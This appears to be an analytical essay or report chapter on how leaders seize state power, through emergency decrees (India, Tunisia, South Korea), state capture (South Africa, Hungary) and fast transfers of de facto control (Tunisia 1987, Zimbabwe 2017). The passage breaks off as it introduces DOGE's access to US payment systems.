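The German jurist Carl Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the claim that "sovereign is he who decides on the exception". He argued that legal rules assume normal conditions and that nobody can list in advance every danger a state may face or every measure it may need. Somebody must therefore judge whether the danger is extreme and what to do about it. Laws can specify who makes that judgement but can't settle it in advance, so in Schmitt's view whoever makes it holds ultimate power. If he was right, there is little point in asking whether an emergency seizure of power is lawful, because the law can't bind the person who declares the exception.

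Germany soon provided an example. Article 48 of its constitution let the president suspend seven listed rights in an emergency, but he had to restore them if parliament, the Reichstag, demanded it. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire in the Reichstag building, President Paul von Hindenburg suspended all seven. Adolf Hitler had been chancellor for four weeks. Hindenburg had already dissolved the Reichstag, so it could not object, and police arrested thousands of Communists. On 23 March a new Reichstag, with its Communist members in custody or in hiding, gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party that spring and defended its rule. These events show that a legal limit is useless when the body that should enforce it can't meet, but they don't prove that law can never govern an emergency.

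Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, took the opposing view in "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), which he wrote after the September 11 attacks. He accepted that the executive must be able to act at once, but argued that the legislature should decide how long the emergency lasts. In his design, the president acts alone only until the legislature can meet. A simple majority can then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two-month extension needs 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and any later ones 80 percent.

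In a legislature of 300 where everybody votes, 150 members could end the emergency at the first vote, and 121, 91 and finally 61 could end it at the later thresholds. Ackerman expected some of the government's opponents to vote for an extension if the danger was real and continuing, but not if the leader merely wanted to keep the powers.

Ackerman doesn't try to list every danger, so Schmitt's point that emergencies can't be foreseen does little to weaken his scheme. A leader who ignores the vote on extending emergency powers is a harder problem. But if the leader loses that vote and keeps the powers anyway, soldiers and officials at least have a clear breach of the law to react to, which they would not have in an open-ended emergency.

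There is some evidence that written rules restrain governments. In a summary of his work with Bjørnskov, Voigt reports that governments declare more emergencies where the constitution makes this easier, and that countries with no emergency provisions declare even more, other things being equal. He suggests that the provisions can protect politicians and citizens from their own tendency to overreact in a crisis.

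### India, 1975

On 12 June 1975 the Allahabad High Court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of breaking election law in her 1971 campaign. It voided her election to parliament and barred her from elected office for six years. The Supreme Court let her remain prime minister during her appeal, but without a vote in parliament.

Late on 25 June, at Gandhi's request, President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed proclaimed an emergency under Article 352 of the constitution. That article allowed him to do so if he was "satisfied" that war, external aggression or "internal disturbance" threatened India's security. Parliament had two months to approve the proclamation. Gandhi told her cabinet only the next morning, after police had begun arresting opposition leaders and a power cut had stopped most Delhi newspapers from printing.

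The lower house approved the emergency in July by 336 votes to 59, while many opposition members were in jail. That was 85 percent of the votes cast, above even Ackerman's highest threshold, but only about 65 percent of the whole house. A scheme like Ackerman's therefore has to require a share of all seats, not of votes cast, or the government can raise its share by arresting opponents.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a five-country study notes that parliament then amended the constitution to limit judicial review of emergency declarations, a change that was later reversed. Another amendment barred courts from reviewing the prime minister's election. In November 1975 the Supreme Court struck down part of that amendment but upheld Gandhi's election under rules that parliament had changed retroactively. In April 1976 it ruled four to one that detainees could not challenge their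 detention while the emergency suspended their access to the courts, although nine high courts had held the opposite.

The government detained more than 100,000 people, and parliament postponed the election due in 1976. Gandhi called one in January 1977 and lost it in March, and the emergency ended after twenty-one months. *When Democracy Breaks*, a volume of case studies, names India and ancient Athens as its clearest cases of broken democracies rebuilding themselves. In 1978 the new parliament replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for declaring an emergency, and required a written cabinet decision followed by a two-thirds vote in parliament within a month. The emergency had ended because Gandhi chose to hold an election she apparently expected to win, not because of the original safeguards.

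### Tunisia, 2021

President Kais Saied of Tunisia, a former lecturer in constitutional law, had no party of his own and had long been in dispute with parliament. On 25 July 2021, after a day of protests over the economy and the pandemic, he dismissed the prime minister, suspended parliament for thirty days and lifted its members' immunity from prosecution. Soldiers blocked the gates of parliament that night.

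Saied relied on Article 80 of the 2014 constitution, which let the president take exceptional measures against an imminent danger to the state. The article required the president to consult the prime minister and the speaker of parliament first, but the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, denied that Saied had consulted him. It also required parliament to remain in continuous session and forbade the president to dissolve it. Saied argued that he had frozen parliament, not dissolved it, but this reading is hard to defend because a frozen parliament isn't in continuous session.

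After thirty days, the speaker or thirty members could ask the Constitutional Court whether the danger still existed. But Tunisia had no Constitutional Court, because parliament had failed for years to agree on the judges it was responsible for choosing. In April 2021 Saied had refused to sign a bill that would have made agreement easier.

Saied extended the measures indefinitely in August, and in September he set aside most of the constitution and gave himself the power to legislate by decree. In February 2022 he replaced the council that oversaw judges. When members of parliament met online in March and voted to cancel his measures, he dissolved parliament. He dismissed 57 judges in June, and in July voters approved his new constitution with turnout of about 30 percent. That September the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ordered Tunisia to return to constitutional democracy within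 two years. Saied did not comply, and in October 2024 he won a second term with about 90 percent of the vote against only two other candidates, one of whom was in prison.

### South Korea, 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea also faced a hostile legislature, in which the opposition had a large majority. He declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. Article 77 of the constitution allows this in war, armed conflict or a similar national emergency. Martial law can restrict the press, public meetings, and the powers of the government and courts, but the article gives the president no authority over the National Assembly. The president must lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it.

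The order that followed banned political activity, and Yoon's government told soldiers to seize the buildings of the Assembly and the election commission, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Lawmakers broke through the cordon, and at about one in the morning the 190 who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. They needed 151 votes in the 300-seat Assembly, so the motion would have failed if soldiers had kept out another forty members. The cabinet lifted martial law before dawn, about six hours after Yoon had declared it. The institute credits the crowds, parliamentary staff and some hesitation within the security forces.

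The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. It found that his decree lacked legal grounds and was issued without following the required procedure (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, Associated Press). In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. He has appealed, and the appeals court is due to rule on 26 January 2027.

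Yoon's separate seven-year sentence became final in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld findings that he had violated cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsified the official proclamation to hide this, and used presidential guards to resist arrest. He had called eleven ministers to his office shortly before the broadcast, but several testified that he only informed them of his decision. He told nine others too late or not at all. CNA's *Seoul court upholds ex-president Yoon's election conviction* reports that in November 2026 an appeals court also upheld his suspended sentence for false campaign statements, a conviction that could invalidate his 2022 election victory if it stands.

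The most recent ruling in the martial law cases concerns Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court held that the declaration was unconstitutional and illegal, according to Anews' *South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence* (2026). But it overturned part of Han's conviction and sent his case back to the appeals court. The judges decided by nine votes to three that prosecutors had not proved he meant to help Yoon when he proposed a cabinet meeting, KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports. The court left other findings in place, including that Han had discussed cutting off water and electricity to critical media. He remains in custody.

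The majority's reasoning also shows that the cabinet gave little protection, because a duty to consult people who can't refuse barely slows a president down. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*, the meeting could not have constrained Yoon, who went on television as soon as he had a quorum.

### Why the outcomes differed

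| | India, June 1975 | Tunisia, July 2021 | South Korea, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | Article 352 | Article 80 | Article 77 |
| Body that could review it | Parliament, within two months | Constitutional Court, after thirty days | National Assembly, at once |
| What that body did | Approved, with opponents in jail | Nothing, because it did not exist | Voted to end martial law |
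| Declaration | Followed the text, but on a doubtful ground | Broke the text | Broke the text |
| Outcome | Leader lost an election after 21 months | Leader won a second term in 2024 | Cabinet lifted it in about six hours |

In India and Tunisia, the law delayed review, which gave the leader time to act against opponents in parliament. South Korea's constitution did not allow that delay. But an immediate vote would not have stopped Gandhi, because her party held about two-thirds of the lower house, while Yoon's held barely a third of the Assembly. Early review seems to help only when the reviewers are willing to reject the emergency and can physically meet.

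South Korea is also a difficult case for Schmitt's theory. Yoon decided that there was an exception, and the Assembly rejected his decision within hours. A follower of Schmitt could reply that the real sovereign was the Assembly, or the soldiers who hesitated to stop it, but then "sovereign" would just mean whoever won, and we couldn't use the theory to predict who that would be.

### Were these illegal acts with a legal pretext?

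A sceptic could argue that every fast seizure of power is illegal, even when its leaders cite an article of the constitution. That fairly describes South Korea, where independent courts have repeatedly found that the leader's actions were illegal. It also fits Tunisia, where the constitution required parliament to stay in session.

India's emergency is harder to call unlawful. The president declared himself satisfied that a grave emergency existed, as Article 352 required, and parliament approved the declaration in time. The Shah Commission, an official inquiry that reported in 1978, found no breakdown of law and order that could justify the emergency. But the article's wording did not require the president to prove that a disturbance existed, only to be satisfied that it did. Anyone who calls the declaration unlawful has to argue that bad faith invalidates an act that otherwise follows the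 rules. Many legal systems accept that principle, but applying it requires a court that is willing and able to examine the leader's motives.

India's Supreme Court was under pressure, though it was not simply an arm of the government. In 1973 the government had passed over three senior judges to choose a more agreeable chief justice, and in 1977 it passed over the judge who had dissented in the detention case. This pressure makes the court's rulings weaker evidence of legality. The declaration was formally lawful, but the legality of much that followed is contested. India is therefore an imperfect example of a fast, lawful seizure of power, though still the best of the three.

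A government can also declare an emergency lawfully and then act unlawfully under it. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classifies 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about 13 percent, as unlawful. It counts an emergency as unlawful if the government declares it improperly, exceeds its powers during it or keeps it in force too long. Most of the 853 were responses to crises, not attempts to seize power, so the figure doesn't show that most emergency power grabs are lawful.

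Unlawful emergencies were more common in autocracies than in democracies, and more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. They were also more common where a second chamber had to approve the emergency, possibly because leaders who expect to lose a vote skip it. An extra safeguard may therefore produce more violations as well as more restraint. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were instead substantially more likely in democracies, which suggests that governments can break emergency law without planning to seize power.

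Turkey in 2016 shows how a leader can exploit a genuine emergency. Soldiers had just tried to overthrow the government, and parliament approved the declaration of emergency within a day. Erdoğan's government then fired more than 140,000 people and closed 1,500 civil groups, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). Voters approved a new presidential system in a referendum while the emergency was still in force. The declaration was lawful and had an obvious cause, but that does not justify using it to remove critics who had nothing to do with the coup.

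Turkey's Constitutional Court refused to review the decrees in October 2016, although it had reviewed emergency decrees in the 1990s. Police had arrested two of its judges after the coup attempt. Venezuela's supreme court went further that year and upheld an economic emergency that the National Assembly, which the opposition had just won, had rejected. The constitution required the Assembly's approval. The Assembly's outgoing majority had added loyal judges to the court weeks earlier. Such a court's approval shows who controls it and doesn't make the act lawful.

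### Do emergencies cause democratic decline?

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020), a study of sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016, found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if 4 in 100 democracies would otherwise have begun to erode, the figure would rise to 7.

The estimate is also less precise than it looks. The first version of the study, in 2019, put the increase at 59 percent. The two researchers wrote in Good Authority that the V-Dem data contained 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown, a small number from which to estimate the effect of any one factor. They allowed for factors including economic development and inequality. They reported that 86 percent of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy, but that figure means little without the collapse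 rate for declines that didn't coincide with one.

The main difficulty is telling whether emergency powers cause democratic decline. A riot or an insurgency could lead a government to declare an emergency and also damage democracy directly. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as part of the plan, in which case the powers speed up a decline that would have happened anyway. The Israel Democracy Institute concludes from a study of five countries that emergencies accelerate the erosion of democracy. But it chose countries where democracy had already declined, so the study can show how leaders used emergencies but not how much emergencies raise the risk of decline.

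Natural disasters offer a better test because leaders don't cause them. Voigt reports from his work with Bjørnskov that basic human rights deteriorated more after natural disasters in countries where declaring an emergency was easier. This suggests that permissive emergency rules can do harm even when nobody planned the crisis. But the result concerns human rights, not democracy as a whole, and countries that make emergencies easy to declare may differ from others in ways that also affect human rights.

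In the introduction to their 2024 book *State of Emergency*, Bjørnskov and Voigt report that countries take longer to return to their earlier condition after an emergency when the constitution lets the executive gain substantially more power.

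## Slow seizures of power, hidden and open

A leader who declares an emergency has to do so publicly, because the declaration is useless unless soldiers and officials hear it. People who take power slowly can choose how much to hide. In South Africa, the Gupta family and its allies in government spent most of a decade gaining influence over large state companies and concealed the payments involved. In Hungary, over much the same period, the governing party changed the constitution, the courts and the election rules through recorded parliamentary votes. Comparing the two should show how secrecy affects a slow takeover, but the comparison is imperfect because the South African network also broke the law, while the Hungarian government mostly didn't.

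### What state capture means

The idea of state capture comes from research on the former Soviet bloc in the late 1990s. Hellman and Kaufmann's *State Capture in Transition* defines it as an effort by people or firms to shape laws, policies or regulations to their own advantage by giving officials illicit private gains. The paper contrasts state capture with administrative corruption, which changes how officials apply a rule. Whatever the size of the bribe, a factory owner who bribes an inspector to overlook a pollution limit commits administrative corruption, while one who bribes legislators to raise the limit captures the state.

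*Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) also distinguishes capture from influence, which is shaping the rules without paying anyone. Large, old firms with ties to the state tended to have influence. Newer private firms often lacked it and paid instead, and those with insecure property rights were almost twice as likely to pay as those with better protection.

Their evidence was a 1999 survey of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. According to Hellman and Kaufmann's *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* (2001), interviewers met managers or owners face to face, usually 125 to 150 per country but 550 in Russia. They asked whether private payments to officials had directly and significantly affected the firm by influencing decisions in parliament, the executive, the courts, the central bank or political parties. The measure of capture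 in each country was the share of firms that said yes. Other answers identified "captor firms", which had made such payments themselves.

In countries with a lot of capture, captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were over five times as likely to report that their property rights had become more secure. Capture hurt other firms, and average firm growth in these countries was less than half that in low-capture countries. Hellman and colleagues estimate the loss at about ten percentage points of growth over three years.

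Bribes seem to have helped mainly where many officials were selling favours. In low-capture countries, captor firms had few advantages over their rivals. If fast growth had paid for the bribes instead of resulting from them, captor firms should have outgrown their rivals everywhere.

The survey could detect only capture that managers had noticed. If a firm bought a change to an obscure tariff without its competitors realising, their answers would not have reflected it. In the high-capture countries, then, capture must have been fairly widely known among businesspeople, even if most voters knew little about it.

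Capture doesn't have to be illegal either. Hellman and Kaufmann point out that people who control the rules can make their own conduct lawful, for example through permissive laws on lobbying or campaign finance. A 2004 survey of executives in 104 countries suggested that many rich countries had little ordinary bribery but a good deal of capture when quasi-legal forms were included.

### South Africa under Zuma

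The Zondo Commission, a judicial inquiry, heard more than 300 witnesses between 2018 and 2022. Hellman and Kaufmann made a submission to it but offered no opinion on South Africa, which neither had studied. Raymond Zondo, the judge who led the inquiry, wrote that "state capture has been established", as Engineering News reports in *Graft probe makes damning findings against top officials*.

The Guptas' main target was Transnet, the state company that runs South Africa's freight railways and ports. The scheme began with appointments. In 2009 President Jacob Zuma insisted on Siyabonga Gama as chief executive, although Transnet's board preferred another candidate, according to TimesLIVE's *Zondo report unveils a hornets’ nest of corruption and racketeering* (2022). Transnet later dismissed Gama, and Barbara Hogan, the minister responsible for the company, refused to reinstate him. In November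 2010 Zuma replaced her with Malusi Gigaba.

According to Daily Maverick's *Days of Zondo, Part 2*, the commission found that Gigaba was involved in appointing Brian Molefe and Anoj Singh as directors of Transnet and in reinstating Gama as head of its freight rail division. It also found that Iqbal Sharma, an ally of the Guptas, became chair of the board committee that dealt with large purchases, and that significant contracts benefiting the Guptas followed.

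The best known of these was for 1,064 locomotives, and its price rose from R38.6 billion to R54.5 billion. Suppliers paid kickbacks through companies that belonged to the Guptas and their associates. The commission traced R41.2 billion in irregular Transnet contracts, about $2.7 billion at the time, to companies linked to the family or to its associate Salim Essa. The Mail & Guardian reported that the commission's total for all state bodies was R57 billion, more than 97 percent of it from Transnet and the electricity company Eskom. These figures are the value of the tainted contracts, not the amount stolen, since the state received some of the goods it paid for.

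Most of the money came from breaking procurement rules, not from rewriting them, and on Hellman and Kaufmann's definition that looks more like administrative corruption on a huge scale than state capture. But the network also helped decide who would run the companies and which minister would supervise them. South Africa fits much better with the broader definition used by Elizabeth Dávid-Barrett, a political scientist, who describes state capture as narrow interest groups taking control of the institutions that make public policy.

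The starting date is uncertain too. Zuma tried to install Gama in 2009 and changed the minister in 2010, and the commission's final report dates the capture of state companies from 2011. Even counting from 2011, the scheme was slow, running for about six years before Zuma left office.

Ministers and directors took up their posts in public, and Zuma's friendship with the Guptas was well known by 2013, when a plane full of guests for a Gupta family wedding landed at an air force base. But the public couldn't see who had chosen the officials or where the contractors' money went.

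### How the network came to light

In March 2016 the deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, said publicly that the Guptas had offered him the job of finance minister. South Africa's main banks closed the family's accounts around the same time. That November the public protector, an independent ombudsman, published a report on the network and instructed Zuma to set up a judicial inquiry. Journalists obtained a large cache of the family's emails in 2017, and Zuma resigned in February 2018.

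The Conversation's *State capture in South Africa* attributes the fall of the Guptas' network to the country's institutional safeguards, NGOs and democratic culture, and to the greed of the Guptas, who took so much that Transnet, Eskom and other state companies were collapsing within a few years. A more restrained network might have lasted much longer. If so, the networks that investigators uncover are probably greedier than average, and South Africa may be a poor guide to how long hidden capture usually lasts.

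Recovering the money has taken longer than exposing the state capture. On 27 November 2026 the government said it had recovered R17.2 billion linked to state capture, according to *Government recovers R17.2 billion linked to state capture* (2026) by SAnews, the official news service. Six cases had ended, all with convictions, and another 15 were before the courts. The justice minister had given a figure of R8.3 billion in September, reported in SAnews' *SIU, AFU successes underscore government's anti-corruption stance* (2026), but that covered only recoveries by one unit that specialises in seizing assets.

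No court has tried the Gupta brothers at the centre of the scheme. The United Arab Emirates refused to extradite two of them in 2023, and Daily Maverick's *‘No one is immune’* (2026) still called their prosecution an open question in September 2026. By then the head of the prosecuting authority was rebuilding its top anti-corruption unit. Its former head had resigned after another inquiry heard allegations about the unit's work, and several officials were under suspension.

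The government counts 34 of its 60 promised reforms as complete or substantially complete. But Grange (2026) reports in *No procurement watchdog body yet, four years past State Capture report* that the independent agency Zondo recommended to fight procurement corruption did not exist in August 2026. The Constitutional Court has declared the 2024 procurement law invalid, which affects four of the promised reforms.

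### Hungary after 2010

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in Hungary's 2010 election. A single two-thirds vote in the one-chamber parliament was enough to amend the constitution, so Fidesz could change any law, including the constitution, without another party's consent. *Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) describes what Fidesz did with this majority.

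Parliament adopted a new constitution in April 2011, with support only from the governing side. Fidesz also enlarged the constitutional court from eleven judges to fifteen and chose the new members, although it took three years to gain control of the court. At the same time, it gave citizens the right to bring individual complaints to the court. This would increase the court's workload, which gave the government an innocent reason for adding judges. Critics could not tell whether the government was packing the court or giving it the resources it needed.

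Hungary's Fidesz government gained control of the ordinary courts by lowering the judges' retirement age from 70 to 62. Judges reached senior posts through long careers, so many of the oldest led courts. Forcing them out opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. Fidesz also filled other independent bodies with loyalists and lengthened their terms so that they would outlast an ordinary government.

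A new election law also cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, redrew constituency boundaries, and replaced the two-round system in the constituencies with a single round of voting. In 2014 Fidesz won about 45 percent of the party-list vote and 67 percent of the seats. Its share of the vote had fallen by eight percentage points since 2010, but its share of seats had fallen by only about one. The new rules don't fully explain this result, because a divided opposition would have helped the largest party under many systems. But Fidesz kept the two-thirds majority that let it go on changing the constitution.

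The takeover was slow overall but started quickly, with a new constitution within a year of the election. Not every step was lawful. In November 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the sudden cut in judges' retirement age broke EU rules against age discrimination. The ruling came too late to undo much of the damage, since other judges had already taken many of the senior posts. Hungary still belongs among the mostly lawful cases, because its own constitution permitted the main changes.

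### Autocratic legalism and stealth authoritarianism

Scheppele uses "autocratic legalism" to describe how elected leaders use their mandates, along with legal and constitutional change, for an illiberal purpose. The political scientist Javier Corrales used the term first, as Fabio de Sa e Silva notes, but Scheppele popularized it among scholars of law and society. She argues that citizens have learned to watch for tanks and mass arrests, so they are slow to see danger in a new rule on judicial appointments.

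*Stealth Authoritarianism* (Varol, 2015) describes a similar practice, in which governments pursue anti-democratic ends through legal mechanisms that also exist in respected democracies. A government might sue critical journalists for libel instead of jailing them, or prosecute opponents for tax evasion. When critics object to Russia's criminal defamation law, officials can reply that Canada and Italy have such laws too. Varol partly blames foreign governments and NGOs, which judge countries by checklists of obvious abuses, because a government can pass the checklist while weakening its opponents in other ways.

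The word "stealth" is a little misleading for Hungary. Two of Fidesz's main steps were packing courts and replacing the constitution, which Varol lists among the older, more transparent methods. He also concedes that some of the practices he calls stealthy are noticed and condemned. By the standard used here, the acts and the actor were open, and only the aim was partly hidden.

Fidesz's defenders could say that it aimed at ordinary reform. The old constitution formally dated from 1949, under Communist rule, though parliament had rewritten most of it in 1989. A party with two-thirds of the seats was entitled to replace it, and individual Hungarian rules often had counterparts elsewhere in Europe. Scheppele answers that constitutional democracies vary widely for good reasons, but some combinations of legitimate rules are toxic. For example, a long term for a chief prosecutor may be harmless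 where parties have to agree on a candidate, but much less so where one party chooses the prosecutor, the judges and the election commission within a few years.

That answer is convincing about the effect of the rules, but less so about what Orbán intended, though he left some evidence. In a speech printed two months before the 2010 election, he looked forward to fifteen or twenty years of politics dominated by one large party, and in 2014 he said he was building an "illiberal state". A voter could still have read the first speech as a hope of winning several elections fairly. Varol avoids some of this difficulty by defining anti-democratic ends as the erosion of alternation in power. Researchers can then ask whether a new rule makes the government harder to vote out, which is easier to establish than what its leader wants.

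### What exposure changes

In the simple race described earlier, a takeover succeeds if it finishes before opponents discover it and organise against it. Secrecy delayed discovery of the Guptas' takeover by several years. Fidesz acted openly and didn't need that delay, because even opponents who understood everything on the first day lacked the votes to stop it.

Exposure hurt the Guptas because many people could act on it without winning an election. Banks could drop them as customers, and courts could freeze their assets. Foreign companies that had profited from the contracts faced possible bribery charges at home. Hungarians had no comparable way to act on publicity. Parliament had already published the new constitution, so a newspaper that printed it would reveal nothing new. Opponents had to win a court ruling, which became harder as Fidesz appointed more judges, or win an election under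 Fidesz's rules, which they failed to do in 2014, 2018 and 2022.

But exposure alone did not remove Zuma. In August 2017, after the emails became public, he survived a secret no-confidence vote in parliament by 198 votes to 177. His position collapsed only after Cyril Ramaphosa won the leadership of the governing African National Congress (ANC) that December. Ramaphosa beat Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, Zuma's preferred candidate, by 179 votes out of about 4,700. If 90 of Ramaphosa's delegates had switched sides, she would have won, and Zuma might well have finished his term. So opponents in South Africa also needed votes, though at a party conference instead of in a general election.

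It is also unclear how much of the difference between the two countries comes from secrecy and how much from crime. Cases of secret but lawful influence help to separate the two. If journalists discovered that a mining company had quietly written a new tax law through legal lobbying, nobody would have committed a crime, and opponents would need a majority in parliament to repeal the law. They would be in much the same position as Hungary's opposition. Exposure is therefore most dangerous to a network that has broken the law, and only while somebody independent can enforce it. Venezuela's government broke the law openly after 2014 and stayed in power, partly because it controlled the courts.

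### When one takeover is both hidden and open

Most takeovers mix open and hidden methods, so calling South Africa "hidden" and Hungary "open" may reflect where scholars looked more than how the countries differ. In South Africa, the ANC made little secret of placing loyal members in public jobs. This practice, known as "cadre deployment", was official party policy, although Zondo called such appointments "unlawful and unconstitutional", according to The Economist's *The rot that spread*.

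There is plenty of evidence of capture through contracts in Hungary. Open Society Foundations' *Can think tank help expose captured state* uses the country as an example of state capture, in which people write and enforce laws to consolidate control and enrich a few. Mihály Fazekas and István János Tóth have looked for capture in Hungarian procurement data by mapping which public bodies give contracts to which firms. They count corrupt deals as capture when the people behind them cluster around particular parts of the state. Scheppele adds that businesspeople close to the government bought up critical newspapers after a loss of advertising had weakened the papers. The original research on state capture concentrated on private firms, but many scholars now count people inside the state as possible captors, according to R4D's *State Capture Matters*, which summarizes a newer index.

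The objection is a good reason to score each act separately instead of giving a whole country one label. Hungary's constitutional changes were open, while some of its procurement was partly hidden. With separate scores, researchers can also ask whether the open changes protected the hidden procurement.

One case suggests it did. In 2018 the EU's anti-fraud office reported serious irregularities in street-lighting projects carried out by Elios, a company that Orbán's son-in-law had partly owned. The findings made news across Europe, so the irregularities were no longer secret. Hungarian police nevertheless closed their investigation that year, saying they had found no crime, and Hungary paid for the projects itself instead of charging the EU. Varol, citing Scheppele, notes that the public prosecutor's office was one of the institutions Fidesz had filled with loyalists. A more independent prosecutor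 might not have brought charges either. But if loyal officials decide whether to prosecute, exposing a corrupt contract may achieve as little as publicising a constitutional amendment.

Outsiders had more leverage. In December 2022 EU governments suspended about €6.3 billion in funding for Hungary, largely because of problems with public procurement. The decision required a qualified majority of those governments, so Hungary's prosecutors and parliament could not block it.

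## Fast changes of control behind an unchanged constitution

Orbán's party took years partly because it changed the rules before relying on them. People who leave the rules alone can take control much faster. A constitution gives powers to offices, but officeholders can use them only through other people, such as guards, payment clerks and broadcast technicians. If those people begin to obey someone else, that person has taken control, even though nobody has amended the constitution and the same president may still hold office.

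### Two tests of control

De facto control has two parts, each with its own test. The obedience test is whose orders people carry out when orders conflict. The blocking test is who can stop an order by countermanding it, dismissing the person who gave it or cutting off the means to carry it out.

Suppose a president signs every document her chief of staff gives her. As long as they agree, an observer can't tell which of them is in charge. One day she orders the treasury to pay a grant that he opposes. If the treasury pays, she passes the obedience test. If it waits for his approval, he passes that test, but she may still pass the blocking test if she can dismiss him and keep him out of office.

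The two tests often identify different people. A constitutional court, for example, can block a government's orders but can't run a ministry. Someone fully controls an institution only if its staff carry out that person's orders and nobody else can block those orders, and who has control may differ between the army, the budget and the state broadcaster. Both tests work best during a conflict, so outsiders often learn who held control only after a crisis.

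### Tunisia, November 1987

Habib Bourguiba had led Tunisia since independence and been president for life since 1975. By autumn 1987 he was officially 84 and increasingly erratic. He dismissed one minister the day after appointing him. He also demanded new trials for 15 suspected Islamists and wanted 12 of them hanged by the following weekend.

Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, a general who had run military intelligence, became prime minister on 2 October and stayed on as interior minister. Under Article 57 of the constitution, the prime minister took over at once if the president died, resigned or became permanently unable to govern. The article did not specify who should decide that a president was unable to govern.

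On the night of 6 November, Ben Ali gathered seven doctors, two of them from the army, at the interior ministry, where they signed a report that Bourguiba was mentally unfit. According to the journalists Nicolas Beau and Jean-Pierre Tuquoi, one doctor protested that he had not seen Bourguiba for two years, and Ben Ali told him to sign anyway. Ben Ali became president by automatic succession and announced it on the radio the next morning. He added that Tunisians should no longer have to accept automatic succession.

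Ben Ali already commanded the police as interior minister, so the certificate mainly changed who could stop him. On 6 November Bourguiba could still have dismissed him as prime minister, as he had dismissed others. By the next morning Bourguiba was under guard, and nobody in the state could lawfully dismiss Ben Ali.

The takeover was fast, but its legality counts as contested under the rule used here, because the constitution provided for the succession but did not specify how to establish incapacity. Bourguiba may have been unfit. If the doctors had examined him and reached the same conclusion, this would have been an ordinary succession, and the public would have seen much the same thing on the morning of 7 November. In 1988 parliament amended Article 57 to make the speaker interim president, which closed the route Ben Ali had used.

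### Zimbabwe, November 2017

In November 2017 President Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe was 93, and two factions of his party were fighting over who would succeed him. On 6 November he dismissed Vice-President Emmerson Mnangagwa, the rival of the faction around Mugabe's wife, Grace. A week later General Constantino Chiwenga, the commander of the armed forces, warned publicly that the army would step in to end the purge. Armoured vehicles moved towards Harare the next evening. Early on 15 November a general said on state television that this was not a military takeover and that the army was only pursuing criminals around the president.

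Mugabe remained president for six more days. He presided over a university graduation on 17 November, and on 19 November he gave a televised speech with generals beside him but did not resign. He sent a resignation letter on 21 November, after parliament had begun to impeach him. Mnangagwa took office three days later, and by the end of December Chiwenga was vice-president.

Soldiers and broadcasters obeyed the generals from 15 November, and Mugabe could not countermand their orders, although the constitution let only the president deploy the army. But the generals still needed a resignation letter to give his successor a lawful title. Only Mugabe, as president, could write it, and he withheld it for six days.

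On the day Mnangagwa took office, the High Court declared the army's intervention constitutional. It reasoned that unelected people around Mugabe had taken over his functions and that the army had stopped them. The court thus justified one hidden transfer of de facto control by alleging an earlier one. The ruling is weak evidence that the intervention was legal, because the court made the order by consent, with nobody arguing the other side, and the judge, George Chiweshe, was a retired brigadier general whom Mnangagwa later promoted to the Supreme Court. The takeover counts as unlawful because the constitution forbade the deployment and no clearly independent court had approved it, even though Mugabe's resignation followed the prescribed form. In March 2018, Mugabe called the takeover a coup.

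| Case | What was hidden | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | The plan to remove Bourguiba | Bourguiba and the public | Until the next morning |
| Tunisia | How Ben Ali obtained the certificate | The public | Years |
| Tunisia | An alleged Italian role | The public | About a decade, and still disputed |
| Zimbabwe | The army's readiness to act | The public | Until the warning of 13 November |
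| Zimbabwe | The aim of removing Mugabe | The public | A few days |
| Zimbabwe | What the generals told Mugabe in private | The public | Partly still hidden |

The Italian entry rests on a claim by Fulvio Martini, a former head of Italian military intelligence, who said in the late 1990s that Italy had helped to arrange Ben Ali's succession. Bettino Craxi, Italy's prime minister for part of the time when the alleged planning took place, denied it. In both countries, the plotters kept the secrets their plan depended on only until they had control. Other facts stayed hidden longer and affected how people judged the takeover, but they came out too late to stop it.

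### Payment and personnel systems in the United States

Ben Ali and Chiwenga relied on armed men. In a state that keeps its records and pays its bills by computer, permissions on those systems may also give someone control. Soon after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team initially headed by Elon Musk, obtained many such permissions.

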